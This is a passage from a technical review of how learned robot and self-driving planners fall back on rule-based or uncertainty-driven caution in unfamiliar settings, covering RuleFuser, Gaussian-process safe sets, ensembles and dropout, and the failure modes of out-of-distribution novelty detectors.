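The same construction also works for rules that don't come from physics. *RuleFuser* (Patrikar, Veer and colleagues, 2024) applies it to a planner for self-driving cars that learns by imitation: it trains on recordings of human drivers and tries to reproduce what they did. Such a planner picks up habits that are hard to write down, but its training includes no explicit traffic rules.

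Earlier evidential work on driving predicted what other road users would do, and in unfamiliar scenes it fell back to an uninformed forecast, in which anything might happen. Patrikar and colleagues point out that this fallback is no use to a planner, which has to pick one path for the car.

RuleFuser first generates a set of possible paths for the next three seconds. A rule-based planner then scores each path against seven rules, ranked from most to least important: avoid collisions, stay on the drivable area, obey traffic lights, keep to the speed limit, make progress, stay near the planned route, and stay aligned with it. The ranking lets the car break a lower-ranked rule to satisfy a higher-ranked one, for instance by exceeding the speed limit to avoid a crash.

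The next step turns scores into pseudo-counts. If path k has score R_k, its prior probability is

p_k = exp(R_k/ζ) / Σ exp(R_j/ζ),

and its pseudo-count is N_prior × p_k. The constant ζ sets how sharply the prior favours the best path. Suppose three paths score 2, 1 and 0, ζ is 1 and N_prior is 100. The prior probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the paths start with 67, 24 and 9 pseudo-counts.

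The network adds its own evidence for each path to the evidence from the rules, and the car takes the path with the largest total. In a familiar street, the network might contribute 100, 900 and 0, and the second path wins by 924 to 167. In a foreign city, it might contribute only 2, 18 and 0. The network still gives the second path the most evidence, but the first path now wins by 69 to 42.

Patrikar and colleagues tested this on nuPlan, a collection of real driving recordings from several cities. They trained the planner on recordings from Boston and treated Singapore, where people drive on the left, as OOD, then swapped the two cities. The safety score in the table is based on whether each plan would have hit another road user or left the road. It runs from 0 to 100, and lower is better.

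| Test | Imitation alone | Rules alone | RuleFuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in Boston, tested in Boston | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Trained in Boston, tested in Singapore | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Trained in Singapore, tested in Singapore | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Trained in Singapore, tested in Boston | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.61 |

The main result is an average safety improvement of 38.43 per cent over the imitation planner in the foreign city, but the improvement was much larger in Singapore (58.18 per cent) than in Boston (18.67 per cent).

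In Singapore, nearly all of RuleFuser's performance came from the rules. A car that followed them everywhere and ignored the network would have scored 0.25, almost as good as RuleFuser's 0.23. In Boston, the rules alone were no safer than imitation. The rule-based planner assumes that every other vehicle will keep its current speed and direction. This is a poor assumption in dense traffic, and the Boston scenes had about 11 neighbouring vehicles on average, compared with 3 in Singapore. In one case, the planner moved the car off too slowly and the vehicle behind hit it.

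In Boston, RuleFuser still beat both of the planners it combines. It also beat them on familiar streets, where the fallback should hardly matter, which suggests that some of the gain comes from combining two planners that make different mistakes, whether or not the scene is new. When Patrikar and colleagues instead mixed the two planners in a fixed proportion, the mixture was less safe for the same closeness to human driving, so recognising new scenes also helped.

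The network's evidence helps to explain why the fallback was only partial. For the planner trained in Boston, the average total evidence fell from 10.4 million in Boston to 3.5 million in Singapore. For the planner trained in Singapore, it fell only from 1.07 million in Singapore to 0.85 million in Boston. If N_prior were 1 million for this planner, the prior's share would rise from 48 to 54 per cent. An average drop of a fifth can't move much control from the network to the rules, although the average can hide large drops in particular scenes because many scenes in a foreign city are ordinary, such as following a lane straight ahead.

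N_prior therefore acts more like a general setting for how closely the car follows the rules than a safeguard for rare occasions. Patrikar and colleagues tried 15 values. Plans were close to those of human drivers at small values and to the rule-based planner's at large ones, and the safest plans came from values in between. A designer can change N_prior without retraining the network. Patrikar and colleagues chose its value using only recordings from the familiar city.

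On familiar streets, with training and testing both in Boston, RuleFuser's safest setting improved safety by about 7 per cent over the imitation planner, but its plans were on average 71 per cent farther from the human driver's actual path than the imitation planner's were. Some of that distance may be harmless, since a human driver's path is seldom the only good one.

All of these figures come from comparing three-second plans with recordings. The other vehicles followed their recorded paths whatever the planner chose, and no plan affected the situation in which the next one was made. Patrikar and colleagues left it to future work to test the planner in a simulation where the car carries out its plans.

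### Choosing between a switch and a blend

A switch is the easier of the two to build. It needs a novelty score, a threshold and a cautious planner, which can be any program the designer trusts. The designer can add the switch to a finished network and test the cautious planner separately. Any guarantee that planner offers holds in full while it is in control, provided it takes over from a state it can handle.

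To blend the rule with the network's output, the designer has to express it in the same terms, such as a distribution over traction values or a score for each of a fixed set of paths. Some rules don't translate well. The 2015 prior, for example, used a stopping distance in place of the baseline planner's full emergency stop. The designer also has to choose the prior's strength relative to evidence whose scale is partly arbitrary. Cai and colleagues, for instance, increase the evidence budget exponentially with the number of learned features to avoid numerical problems.

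Blending also weakens the rule by degrees as the evidence grows, whereas a switch applies it either completely or not at all.

That same abruptness is the switch's main drawback. Suppose the evidence hovers around 12, which is also the prior's strength. When it falls from 13 to 11, the prior's share in a blend rises only from 48 to 52 per cent, but a switch with its threshold at 12 transfers control entirely to the rule, and can reverse this at the next reading. Designers can reduce this switching by requiring several novel readings in a row, but each extra reading delays the fallback. Chen, Yoon and Shao (2020), in *Task-Aware Novelty Detection for Visual-based Deep Learning in Autonomous Systems*, suggest using the novelty score itself, so that a car might slow down when a situation is highly novel.

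The choice of what to blend also matters. If one planner steers left around a tree and the other steers right, the average of their commands leads into the trunk. RuleFuser avoids this by adding up support for whole paths and then choosing one, and PIETRA by blending forecasts of the ground before planning.

Current evidence suggests that a designer with a trusted cautious planner loses little by starting with a switch rather than a blend. In a single simulated terrain, forecasting error was about 3, and blending's was only 0.08 lower than switching's. Blending is more attractive when the rule and the network are each right about different things, as in Boston traffic, because a switch discards one of them.

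High speed is a problem for both, because the robot has to recognise an unfamiliar place before it can respond to it. A car that travels at 8 m/s and takes ten images a second moves 80 centimetres between images, and it needs about 7 metres to stop. If the first unfamiliar image arrives as the car rounds a corner, the car will already be going faster than the cautious rule allows when that rule takes effect.

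## Can a model's own uncertainty make the robot cautious without a written rule?

The planners described so far fall back on something a person wrote, such as a stopping rule, a physics model or a list of traffic rules. Another group of methods leaves such rules out of the prior. The model outputs an uncertainty with each prediction, and the planner acts more cautiously as the uncertainty grows. Designers would then not have to describe safe behaviour for every kind of place. But the planner needs something that makes it respond to uncertainty. The 2015 planner sped up in the forest because, without its stopping rule, it had nothing that did this.

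### What a Gaussian process predicts away from its data

Engineers often use a Gaussian process, the model that Richter and colleagues rejected as too slow for their planner, to correct a physics model. It learns the error, which is the difference between what the physics model predicts in situation x and what the robot actually does. The designer chooses a prior mean m(x) for this error, usually zero, and a kernel k(x, x′) that sets how closely the errors in two situations are related. After some measurements, each with noise of variance λ², the prediction for a new situation x is a bell curve with

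mean = m(x) + cᵀ(K + λ²I)⁻¹r

variance = k(x, x) − cᵀ(K + λ²I)⁻¹c.

Here c is the list of kernel values between x and each measured situation, K is the matrix of kernel values between the measured situations, I is the identity matrix, and r is the list of differences between the measurements and the prior mean. With a bell-shaped kernel, every entry of c shrinks towards zero as x moves away from the data. Both correction terms then vanish, which leaves the prior mean m(x) and the prior variance k(x, x).

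As an invented example, suppose a physics model predicts that a car brakes at 5 m/s² on any surface. In a single test on 2 centimetres of sand, the car brakes at only 4 m/s². A Gaussian process learns the error as a function of sand depth. Its prior has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 m/s², and the measurement noise is 0.1 m/s². The kernel is k = exp(−Δ²/2), where Δ is the difference in depth in centimetres. With one measured error of −1, the formulas reduce to

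mean = −k/1.01 and variance = 1 − k²/1.01.

| Sand depth | Kernel value k | Predicted braking (m/s²) | Standard deviation | Prediction minus two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cm | 1 | 4.0 | 0.1 | 3.8 |
| 3 cm | 0.61 | 4.4 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| 4 cm | 0.14 | 4.9 | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| 6 cm | 0.0003 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

In sand 6 centimetres deep, the test no longer affects the prediction, which returns to the prior. Using the average alone would be dangerous there, because it implies that the car brakes better on deep sand than on shallow sand. From 4 m/s, the average gives a braking distance of 1.6 metres, while the cautious figure in the last column gives 2.7 metres.

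The extra metre comes from the prior standard deviation, which the designer chose. If deep sand cuts braking to 1 m/s², the car needs 8 metres to stop, far more than the cautious estimate. Like the 2015 planner, a Gaussian process falls back on a prior when data run out, but that prior describes how wrong the physics model might be rather than which actions are safe.

For a fixed kernel, the uncertainty depends on where the measurements were made but not on the measured values, r, which don't appear in the variance formula. A surprising result therefore leaves the uncertainty unchanged.

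### Uncertainty that shrinks the safe set

*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) uses these intervals to limit where a drone may fly. The framework assumes that the model error always takes the most harmful value within the Gaussian process's 95 per cent interval. A numerical method called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability then finds the safe set, which contains the states from which the drone can avoid the floor and ceiling indefinitely despite that error. A learning algorithm can fly the drone without restriction inside the safe set, and a safety controller takes over at its edge.

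A wider interval makes the opponent stronger and the safe set smaller. Suppose a drone is falling at 2 m/s and can accelerate upwards at 4 m/s² on full thrust. By the stopping formula, it needs 0.5 metres to stop its fall. If model error could reduce that acceleration by 1.5 m/s², it needs 0.8 metres, so heights between 0.5 and 0.8 metres are no longer safe at that speed.

In the first flight test, Fisac and colleagues assumed an error of up to 1.5 m/s² everywhere. The learning algorithm started with no skill and let the drone drop. The safety controller stopped the fall with full thrust. After about a minute, the drone was roughly following its target heights, and it never crashed.

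In a second test, a Gaussian process replaced the fixed range after 10 seconds of flight. With so little data, its intervals were inaccurate and the new safe set was too large. A separate check kept the drone safe by comparing new measurements with the interval. If the interval looks unreliable, the safety controller takes over early. The model fitted to 20 seconds of data gave a smaller safe set, and the check did not intervene again.

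In a third test, Fisac and colleagues switched on a fan that disturbed the air near the floor. The drone stayed out of the disturbed air with the check but repeatedly hit the ground without it. The heights were familiar and only the air had changed, so a measure of distance from past data would not have revealed the danger.

The guarantee requires the error to depend only on the drone's state and to vary smoothly with it. The controller must also have the exact state, which an external motion-capture system supplied in the tests. Finally, the interval must contain the true error at every point on some boundary that lies within the safe set and encloses the drone. The interval's 95 per cent probability applies to each state separately, and calculating the probability for a whole boundary is slow, so only the drone's current state was checked during the flights. This gives a weaker, local guarantee.

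Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, apply the uncertainty to a plan several steps long:

1. From the current state, the planner computes an ellipsoid that should contain every next state consistent with the Gaussian process's interval.
2. It repeats the calculation from that whole ellipsoid, so uncertainty builds up from step to step.
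3. It accepts a plan only if every ellipsoid stays within the robot's limits and the last one fits inside a known safe region, where a backup controller can hold the robot.
4. The robot carries out the first action and plans again. If it finds no acceptable plan, it follows the rest of the previous one back to the safe region.

Where data are scarce, the ellipsoids are larger and fewer plans pass the test, so the robot can't go as far from the safe region. Koller and colleagues prove that the robot stays within its limits at all times with probability at least 1 − δ, provided each interval extends β standard deviations either side of the mean, where

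β = B + 4λ√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)).

B is an upper limit on how irregular the error function is, λ is the noise level and γ measures how much the data could reveal about the function. With λ = 0.1, γ = 10 and δ = 0.01, β is about 2.6 if B is 1 and about 11.6 if B is 10. Measurements alone can't establish B, because a function can look smooth at every tested point and jump in between. The proof also requires a backup controller with a known safe region, and Koller and colleagues acknowledge that these are difficult to find in general.

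They tested the method only on balancing a simulated pendulum upright. It explored best with four-step plans. Shorter plans kept it near the safe region, and five-step plans slowed exploration because the uncertainty at the end of the plan was so large. They fixed β at 2 because the theoretical value can be too conservative, so the proof doesn't cover the controller they tested. *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (2025) belongs to the same line of research.

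### A guarantee with probability 1

*Bayesian Learning-Based Adaptive Control for Safety Critical Systems* (Fan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) describes a controller for fast Mars rovers. A learned model estimates the error in the rover's predicted motion as a mean and a standard deviation. The controller subtracts the mean from its commands and limits motion towards obstacles more strictly as the standard deviation grows.

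They prove that the rover stays safe with probability 1, assuming the standard deviation accurately captures all the remaining model error. But the main difficulty is knowing whether a learned uncertainty is accurate on new ground. The controller may also relax the safety constraint when the rover's physical limits make it impossible to satisfy. It then slows the rover as much as possible, but the guarantee no longer holds.

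*On the Problem of Reformulating Systems with Uncertain Dynamics* (2021) identifies another weakness in proofs of this kind. These proofs replace an error that is fixed but unknown with random noise that changes from moment to moment. Because noise partly cancels out over time, this understates the uncertainty that a fixed error builds up. Suppose a rover drifts sideways at a constant unknown speed with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s. After 100 seconds, its position is uncertain by 10 metres. If the proof instead treats the drift as noise that produces the same 0.1 metres of uncertainty after one second, the uncertainty grows with the square root of time and reaches only 1 metre after 100 seconds. Fan and colleagues cite an earlier version of this objection and concede that their learning method is not a faithful approximation.

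Learning cut the average tracking error by 44 per cent on a one-fifth-scale car driving figures of eight at 2 m/s over sand, gravel and rocks. This comparison tests the correction and the uncertainty together, so it doesn't show how much the uncertainty contributed. The car also slowed or stopped for an obstacle placed in its path.

In simulation, Fan and colleagues compared a Gaussian process with two kinds of neural network. All three reduced the tracking error by about 80 per cent in the second minute, but the Gaussian process became too slow to use beyond 500 data points, far fewer than the 50,000 that the 2015 planner had.

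### Asking several networks

Neural networks can handle far more data, as well as camera images. Two common methods estimate their uncertainty by comparing several predictions for the same input.

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately on the same task. In bootstrapping, each network gets its own training set, drawn at random from the original with replacement, so some examples appear more than once and others not at all. Each network also starts from different random weights. The networks should agree where there are many examples, because they all fit similar data there, and disagree where there are few. The standard deviation of their outputs serves as the uncertainty estimate.

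Dropout approximates an ensemble but requires training only one network. During training, the program switches off a random selection of the network's units on every pass, originally to stop the network from fitting its examples too closely. If dropout stays on after training, the same image gives a slightly different output each time, and the spread of the outputs again serves as the uncertainty.

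Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, combined the two in robots that learn from their own crashes. Their network takes a camera image and a planned sequence of actions, and its output f passes through an S-shaped curve L to give a collision probability. The planner uses a deliberately pessimistic version:

cautious risk = L(average of f + w × standard deviation of f).

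The weight w sets how much uncertainty raises the risk. Kahn and colleagues add the uncertainty before applying the curve because the curve flattens near 0 and 1, where large disagreements between networks would almost disappear. They then multiply the cautious risk by a collision cost proportional to the square of the robot's speed.

In this invented example, five networks give the same average in two places but disagree with each other in one of them. The robot's target speed is 1.6 m/s, and w is 2. The planner minimises (1.6 − v)² + 5 × risk × v², where v is the robot's speed. If the risk is the same at every speed, the best speed is 1.6/(1 + 5 × risk).

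| | Familiar place | Unfamiliar place |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs of the five networks | −4.2, −4.1, −4.0, −3.9, −3.8 | −8, −6, −4, −1, −1 |
| Standard deviation | 0.14 | 2.76 |
| Risk from the average alone | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Cautious risk | 2.4% | 82% |
| Best speed | 1.43 m/s | 0.31 m/s |

This result depends on the collision penalty growing with the square of speed. With a fixed penalty, the robot would drive at 1.6 m/s in both places, for the same reason that the 2015 planner without its prior sped up among the trees. When the penalty grows with speed, slowing down is better even if the estimated risk is an uninformative 50 per cent. Kahn and colleagues correctly point out that their robot needs no hand-designed safety controller, but they did write a preference for slow crashes into its cost function.

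Kahn and colleagues simulated a drone that had to fly past a single pillar at 0.5 m/s. When the planner ignored uncertainty, the drone reached the target speed but had high-speed crashes while learning. Including uncertainty made the crashes slower, but giving it too much weight kept the drone from reaching its target speed. To test whether any extra pessimism would have worked as well, they replaced the uncertainty estimate, a standard deviation, with a constant. Small constants didn't make the drone safer, and a large one made it safer but much too slow. Increasing the penalty for collisions didn't reduce crashes. The uncertainty estimates therefore contained useful information about where to be careful.

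The tests on real robots were small:

- A drone with a target speed of 1.6 m/s learned to fly round one obstacle. It had substantially fewer collisions when the planner used uncertainty, but its final performance was worse. A pilot stepped in when a crash was imminent, and each intervention counted as a collision.
- A radio-controlled car with a target speed of 1.2 m/s had 13 per cent fewer crashes above 0.6 m/s. Both versions finished almost 70 per cent of their runs without a collision after training. Kahn and colleagues ran each version's training only twice, so the 13 per cent could easily be chance.

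These experiments measured caution early in training, when every situation is new. Unlike the 2015 forest test, they didn't move a trained robot to a different kind of place. They also relied on low-speed collisions being harmless, which can't be assumed for a car entering a forest at 8 m/s.

### Pedestrians and drones

Lütjens, Everett and How (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, extended the approach to a simulated vehicle that has to avoid a moving pedestrian. Five networks, each run twenty times with dropout, predict the collision probability for 11 possible headings. This takes 32 milliseconds per decision. The planner chooses the heading with the lowest value of

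200 × variance + 25 × average collision probability + 2 × time to goal.

Dividing by 2 converts the penalties into seconds of travel. A collision that is certain to happen counts as much as 12.5 seconds of travel, and a variance of 0.05 counts as much as 5 seconds. Lütjens and colleagues left out the speed term because slowing down isn't always safe, for instance on a motorway. Their vehicle steers away from uncertain regions instead.

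They trained it with obstacles that follow a cooperative avoidance rule, then corrupted its observations in four ways. The table gives the variance summed over all 11 headings and compares collisions with those of a planner that ignored uncertainty.

| Observations | Uncertainty | Collisions compared with the other planner |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.36 | About the same |
| Random noise added | 0.82 | Fewer |
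| Pedestrian's velocity hidden | 1.37 | Fewer |
| One in five observations missing | 1.93 | About the same |
| Pedestrian's position hidden | 2.41 | Fewer |

Uncertainty rose in all four cases of sensor failure, but when observations were missing, a fivefold rise didn't reduce collisions. Lütjens and colleagues also tested the vehicle with pedestrians who wouldn't step aside, the situation that motivated their work. Uncertainty did not rise significantly there, so the vehicle was no more cautious around these pedestrians. They suggest that the pedestrians' behaviour may not have been new to the networks, since cooperative pedestrians also walk in straight lines at a distance, or that dropout may have underestimated the uncertainty.

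Caution can also hinder learning. Lütjens and colleagues found that a vehicle that always avoided uncertainty did not learn to get round a nearby obstacle and crashed in 80 per cent of runs. They solved this by rewarding uncertainty early in training and penalising it later, which is acceptable in a simulator but dangerous on a street.

*Motion Primitives-based Navigation Planning using Deep Collision Prediction* (Nguyen, Fyhn and colleagues, 2022) presents ORACLE, a drone planner that accounts for two kinds of uncertainty. It uses five dropout versions of the image-processing part of its network to account for limited training data, and five slightly different values for the drone's speed and turning rate to account for measurement errors. For each of 64 possible actions, the planner adds a multiple of the combined standard deviation to the average collision cost. It discards any action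 whose total exceeds that of the safest action by more than a set margin, then picks the remaining action that points closest to the goal.

Nguyen and colleagues trained the network on about 1.5 million simulated examples. They then ran simulated flights of up to 100 seconds at 1.25 m/s to compare ORACLE with a naive version that used neither kind of uncertainty.

| Environment | Planner | Flights with a collision | Average flight time |
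|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar obstacles, exact motion estimate | Naive | 0 of 20 | 100 s |
| Familiar obstacles, exact motion estimate | ORACLE | 0 of 20 | 100 s |
| New obstacles, faulty motion estimate | Naive | 20 of 20 | 25.9 s |
| New obstacles, faulty motion estimate | ORACLE | 10 of 20 | 62.9 s |

The drop from 20 to 10 collisions is too large to be chance, though half the flights still ended in a collision. It's hard to know what caused the drop, because the harder environment had both new obstacles and a speed estimate that was 1 m/s too low, so a drone flying at 1.25 m/s had a reading of 0.25 m/s. ORACLE's allowance for measurement error may account for most of the improvement, with dropout contributing little.

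ORACLE's selection rule has a weakness similar to the flat prior's. It compares each action only with the safest one available. If an unfamiliar place raises the estimated danger of every action by the same amount, the planner discards none of them and flies towards the goal. The real drone flew through a corridor with obstacles unlike those in its training, and through 110 metres of an underground mine, but Nguyen and colleagues report no flights of the naive planner there.

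### Does the disagreement grow far from the data?

Richter and Roy chose a separate novelty detector in 2017 because they doubted the uncertainty estimates from ensembles and dropout. Kahn and colleagues were more hopeful that year, arguing that an ensemble is more likely to signal a new environment than a network trained to predict failures, which may wrongly classify an unsafe place as safe. But they conceded that dropout underestimates uncertainty, and that a robot usually has time to run only a few networks, which often makes the estimate inaccurate. They used 50 networks for their simulated drone and five for their real robots.

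Even when the networks disagree more in unfamiliar places, the planner may not become more cautious. The earlier example of a hallway robot in a wood shows why. Its model computed 2 − d from the clear distance d and passed the result through the S-shaped curve. Now suppose an ensemble contains many such lines, all equal to zero at 2 metres, with slopes that average −1 and have a standard deviation of 0.3. With w at 2, the cautious risk is

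- 17 per cent at 6 metres, the edge of the training data;
- 1.8 per cent at 12 metres;
- 0.03 per cent at 22 metres.

The disagreement grows with distance, but the average falls faster, so the planner becomes more confident farther from its data. Only a weight above 3.3 would reverse this. The same could happen with the network that Kahn and colleagues used, because its units' combined output eventually follows a straight line in any direction. However, pixel values are bounded, which limits how far an image can be from the data. A Gaussian process with a bell-shaped kernel avoids the problem because its average returns to the prior along with its uncertainty.

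Tests on standard machine-learning datasets support part of Richter and Roy's doubt. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed ensembles as an alternative to dropout and set the goal that a network should be highly uncertain about data from a different dataset. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) compared many methods and found that the quality of every method's uncertainty estimates fell as the data differed more from the training data. Ensembles did best on most measures but left much room for improvement, and good results on familiar data usually didn't carry over to unfamiliar data. Applying dropout only to a network's last layer, which saves computing time, gave less uncertainty on unfamiliar data than applying it throughout the network.

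These results favour ensembles over dropout where the robot's computer can run enough networks. They don't show whether an ensemble is better than a novelty detector, because the two measure different things. *Robustness to out-of-distribution inputs via taskaware generative uncertainty* notes that approximate Bayesian methods can struggle with out-of-distribution observations, but also that an unfamiliar observation isn't necessarily dangerous. If someone repaints a corridor, an autoencoder used as a novelty detector may flag every image of it and slow the robot needlessly. An ensemble of collision networks slows the robot only if the new paint makes the networks disagree about whether the robot will crash.

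## When does the planner fail to notice that a place is new?

The planner falls back to cautious behaviour only if something triggers the switch. In the 2015 planner, the trigger is a drop in the effective data count N_eff. In the neural-network planners, it is a rise in reconstruction error or ensemble disagreement, or a drop in the density of the learned features. Any of these measures can stay at the level it has in familiar places while the danger grows, and can also react to changes that don't matter.

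### Different places with the same features

Richter and colleagues assume that corners with the same four features are equally dangerous, so a place with different risks should produce different feature values and a lower N_eff. A building with fire doors breaks this assumption. Suppose a car has trained in hallways that always continue, and now approaches a blind corner in an office where 3 corners in 10 hide a closed door. The visible part of the corner matches the training data, so N_eff is 100, while the stopping rule has only five pseudo-counts. With the figures from the earlier worked example, the planner estimates the risk of taking the corner fast at 4/105, or about 4 per cent, when the true risk is 30 per cent.

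Experience would correct the estimate slowly. If each corner counted as a new example with full weight, the car would go through about 33 corners and crash about ten times before the estimate passed 10 per cent, the threshold at which the car slows down in this scenario.

The baseline planner would be safe at this corner, but both planners can fail at a glass wall. Laser beams can pass through clean glass and measure the distance to whatever is behind it. If a pane stands 3 metres ahead of a car travelling at 6 m/s and the next solid wall is 20 metres away, the lidar measures 20 metres of free path. The car needs 4.2 metres to stop, so the stopping rule sets the prior risk to zero, and the data support that estimate. A descending staircase has the same effect on a lidar that scans in one horizontal plane, because the beams cross the opening and hit the far wall. A stronger prior wouldn't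 help, because the prior depends on the same faulty reading.

Richter and colleagues suggest adding features, including some computed from past measurements. A count of closed doors at the last ten corners would distinguish the two buildings, but it wouldn't reveal the glass, which would require another kind of sensor. *Safe Robot Navigation via Multi-Modal Anomaly Detection* (2020) reports that a detector for outdoor terrain worked best when it received depth and surface orientation as well as colour. Its AUROC was over 0.95, meaning there was a more than 95% chance that it would give a random unfamiliar input a higher novelty score than a random familiar one. Guessing would score 0.5. Depth images could show the staircase, but clean glass may be missing from both colour and depth images.

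A model can also have gaps in its knowledge of familiar conditions. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside the conditions it was designed for, and a rare European sign may appear in too few training images. But the model can also fail to learn a sign that the images do include. A score based on distance from the training images is unlikely to reveal that gap.

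### Strange images with familiar codes

Posterior Network, EVORA and PIETRA measure familiarity using features that an encoder has learned. An encoder keeps what helps with its task and has no reason to keep anything else. Suppose one reduces two measurements, the width of a gap and the colour of the ground, to a single number:

z = 1 × width + 0 × colour.

The planner ignores colour because colour never affected the outcome in training. A 3-metre gap gets the code 3 whether it is over grey concrete or a green pond, so a density model fitted to these codes rates the pond as just as familiar as the concrete. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) proves more generally that, for image classifiers, a change in directions the classifier didn't need barely changes the code.

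In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then showed it dogs. A detector that used distances between the network's internal representations of images to flag the dogs as unfamiliar had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing, because training had not required the network to learn what separates dogs from cats.

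Larger networks retain more detail, but the problem shrinks slowly. To measure this, Li and colleagues trained a classifier on labelled codes from both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage that a real detector doesn't have. On a difficult test set, the classifier's AUROC was still more than 5 percentage points below perfect with the largest network they tried, which had been trained on internet-scale data.

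*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes checking whether a network's internal representation contains the features that its output relies on. An image can look valid and produce a confident output even when those features are absent. The check can reveal when these features are missing, but it probably can't reveal an added hazard, such as the pond, that the network never learned to represent.

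### Changes that the sensor cannot measure

A lidar scan of a hallway is much the same whether the floor is dry or slippery. A spill would lengthen the car's braking distance, as wet leaves would in a forest, but it would not change N_eff.

Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, demonstrated the problem with a drone that chose its manoeuvres from a depth image. A fan blew air at up to about 5 m/s. The image couldn't show this, so a detector that relied on the image or on the drone's choice of manoeuvre couldn't detect the wind. Farid and colleagues detected the strongest wind by measuring how close the drone came to obstacles over ten flights.

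Fisac and colleagues' check, which compares predicted with measured motion, can also detect such changes. Both methods can detect a disturbance only after it has affected the robot. A car may not detect that a floor is slippery until it brakes for a corner, when it may already be going too fast.

### Simple images can score as familiar

A density model trained on familiar images can assign a high density to unfamiliar ones, whereas a good novelty detector should assign them a low density. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* when they trained normalizing flows on one set of images and tested them on another. The table gives the results in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood.

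| Training images | New images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of animals and vehicles | 3.46 | House numbers: 2.39 |
| Pictures of clothing | 2.96 | Handwritten digits: 1.83 |

Each colour photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, so a gap of 1.07 bits per number means that, under the model, a typical photograph of a house number is about 2^3,300 times as likely as a typical photograph of the animals and vehicles it trained on. A model trained on house numbers did not make the reverse error of rating animals and vehicles as more likely.

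In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) cite an AUROC of 0.064 for the same pair of image sets. Reversing the score would have raised the AUROC to 0.936, but only someone who had already seen the unfamiliar images would know to reverse it.

Researchers still disagree about why normalizing flows fail to detect unfamiliar images. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that flows learn how neighbouring pixels relate rather than what an image depicts, and these pixel relationships are similar in many kinds of image. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) likewise argues that entropy, roughly how varied the images are, determines which ones a flow scores as likely. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) reports that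 others blame errors in the fitted model.

Any explanation also has to account for why these models never generate the unfamiliar images that they score so highly. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, point out that probability is density multiplied by volume, so a high density in a tiny volume adds up to almost nothing. Suppose a model of three-dimensional data has two parts:

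- a flat sheet with 99.9 per cent of the probability, which has a spread of 1 in two directions and 0.0001 in the third;
- a distant needle with 0.1 per cent of the probability, which has a spread of 1 in one direction and 0.0001 in the other two.

A model's density can be about ten times higher at the centre of a needle-shaped region than at the centre of a sheet-shaped one, even though only one in a thousand generated points comes from the needle. Simple images resemble the needle because they vary in fewer independent ways. Kamkari and colleagues therefore also flag inputs that have a high likelihood but lie where the model's distribution extends in unusually few directions.

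Reconstruction errors have a similar weakness. Chen and colleagues (2020) trained an autoencoder on photographs of real roads and tested it on images from a plain indoor track. Because it reconstructed these images better than its training images, it flagged none of the track as unfamiliar. A blank wall that fills a robot's camera view may be the easiest image to reconstruct, even though it is the worst to drive towards.

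The likelihood reversal seems to be mainly a problem with images. Kim and colleagues found it to be rare across 47 tabular datasets, most with fewer than 100 features, and a flow had the highest average AUROC (0.86) of the 14 methods they compared. This supports fitting the flow to a short list of learned features instead of pixels, as Posterior Network does, although the encoder can still produce features that don't show what is new.

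### Alarms about harmless changes

A planner may work well in a new place, as with the repainted corridor, and a false alarm there takes away the speed that learning was meant to provide.

Farid and colleagues put their simulated drone in new environments where it performed about as well as in training. Two standard detectors, which measure how strongly the network favours its top choice, flagged 100 and 98.6 per cent of groups of ten such environments. The team's own detector, which depends on the drone's performance, flagged 0.1 per cent.

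Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that engineers should judge a monitor by whether it rejects wrong predictions. In their experiments, comparing monitors on how well they recognised new data didn't identify the one that caught errors best.

Chen and colleagues built a detector along these lines for a network that steers a car from camera images. It works as follows:

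1. The steering network predicts an angle from the image.
2. A second calculation produces a saliency map, which marks the pixels that contributed most to that angle.
3. A detector network takes the map and ten numbers from the steering network's last hidden layer, and predicts how many degrees off the steering will be.
4. If the predicted error is above the 99th percentile of the predictions for training images, the image counts as novel.

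The detector was also trained on images with small changes designed to cause steering errors. As Chen and colleagues brightened an image, the detector's score rose with the steering error, while reconstruction scores did not reflect the change. The detector also recognised images from other driving datasets about as well as earlier methods did.

That last test measured whether the images came from a different dataset, not whether the car would have steered badly, so it gives little information about false alarms. The detector is also a learned model, so its predictions of error may be wrong in unfamiliar places too. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it has no firm guarantees.

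### What do novelty detectors measure?

Li and colleagues argue that most detectors built on a trained classifier measure the wrong thing. Some measure whether the classifier is unsure which label to choose. But a photograph of two familiar objects can make it unsure, and it can confidently label an aeroplane a cat if the image has the features that separate cats from dogs. Across 14 image classifiers, detectors of this kind missed over 60 per cent of unfamiliar images on average at a threshold that accepted 95 per cent of familiar ones.
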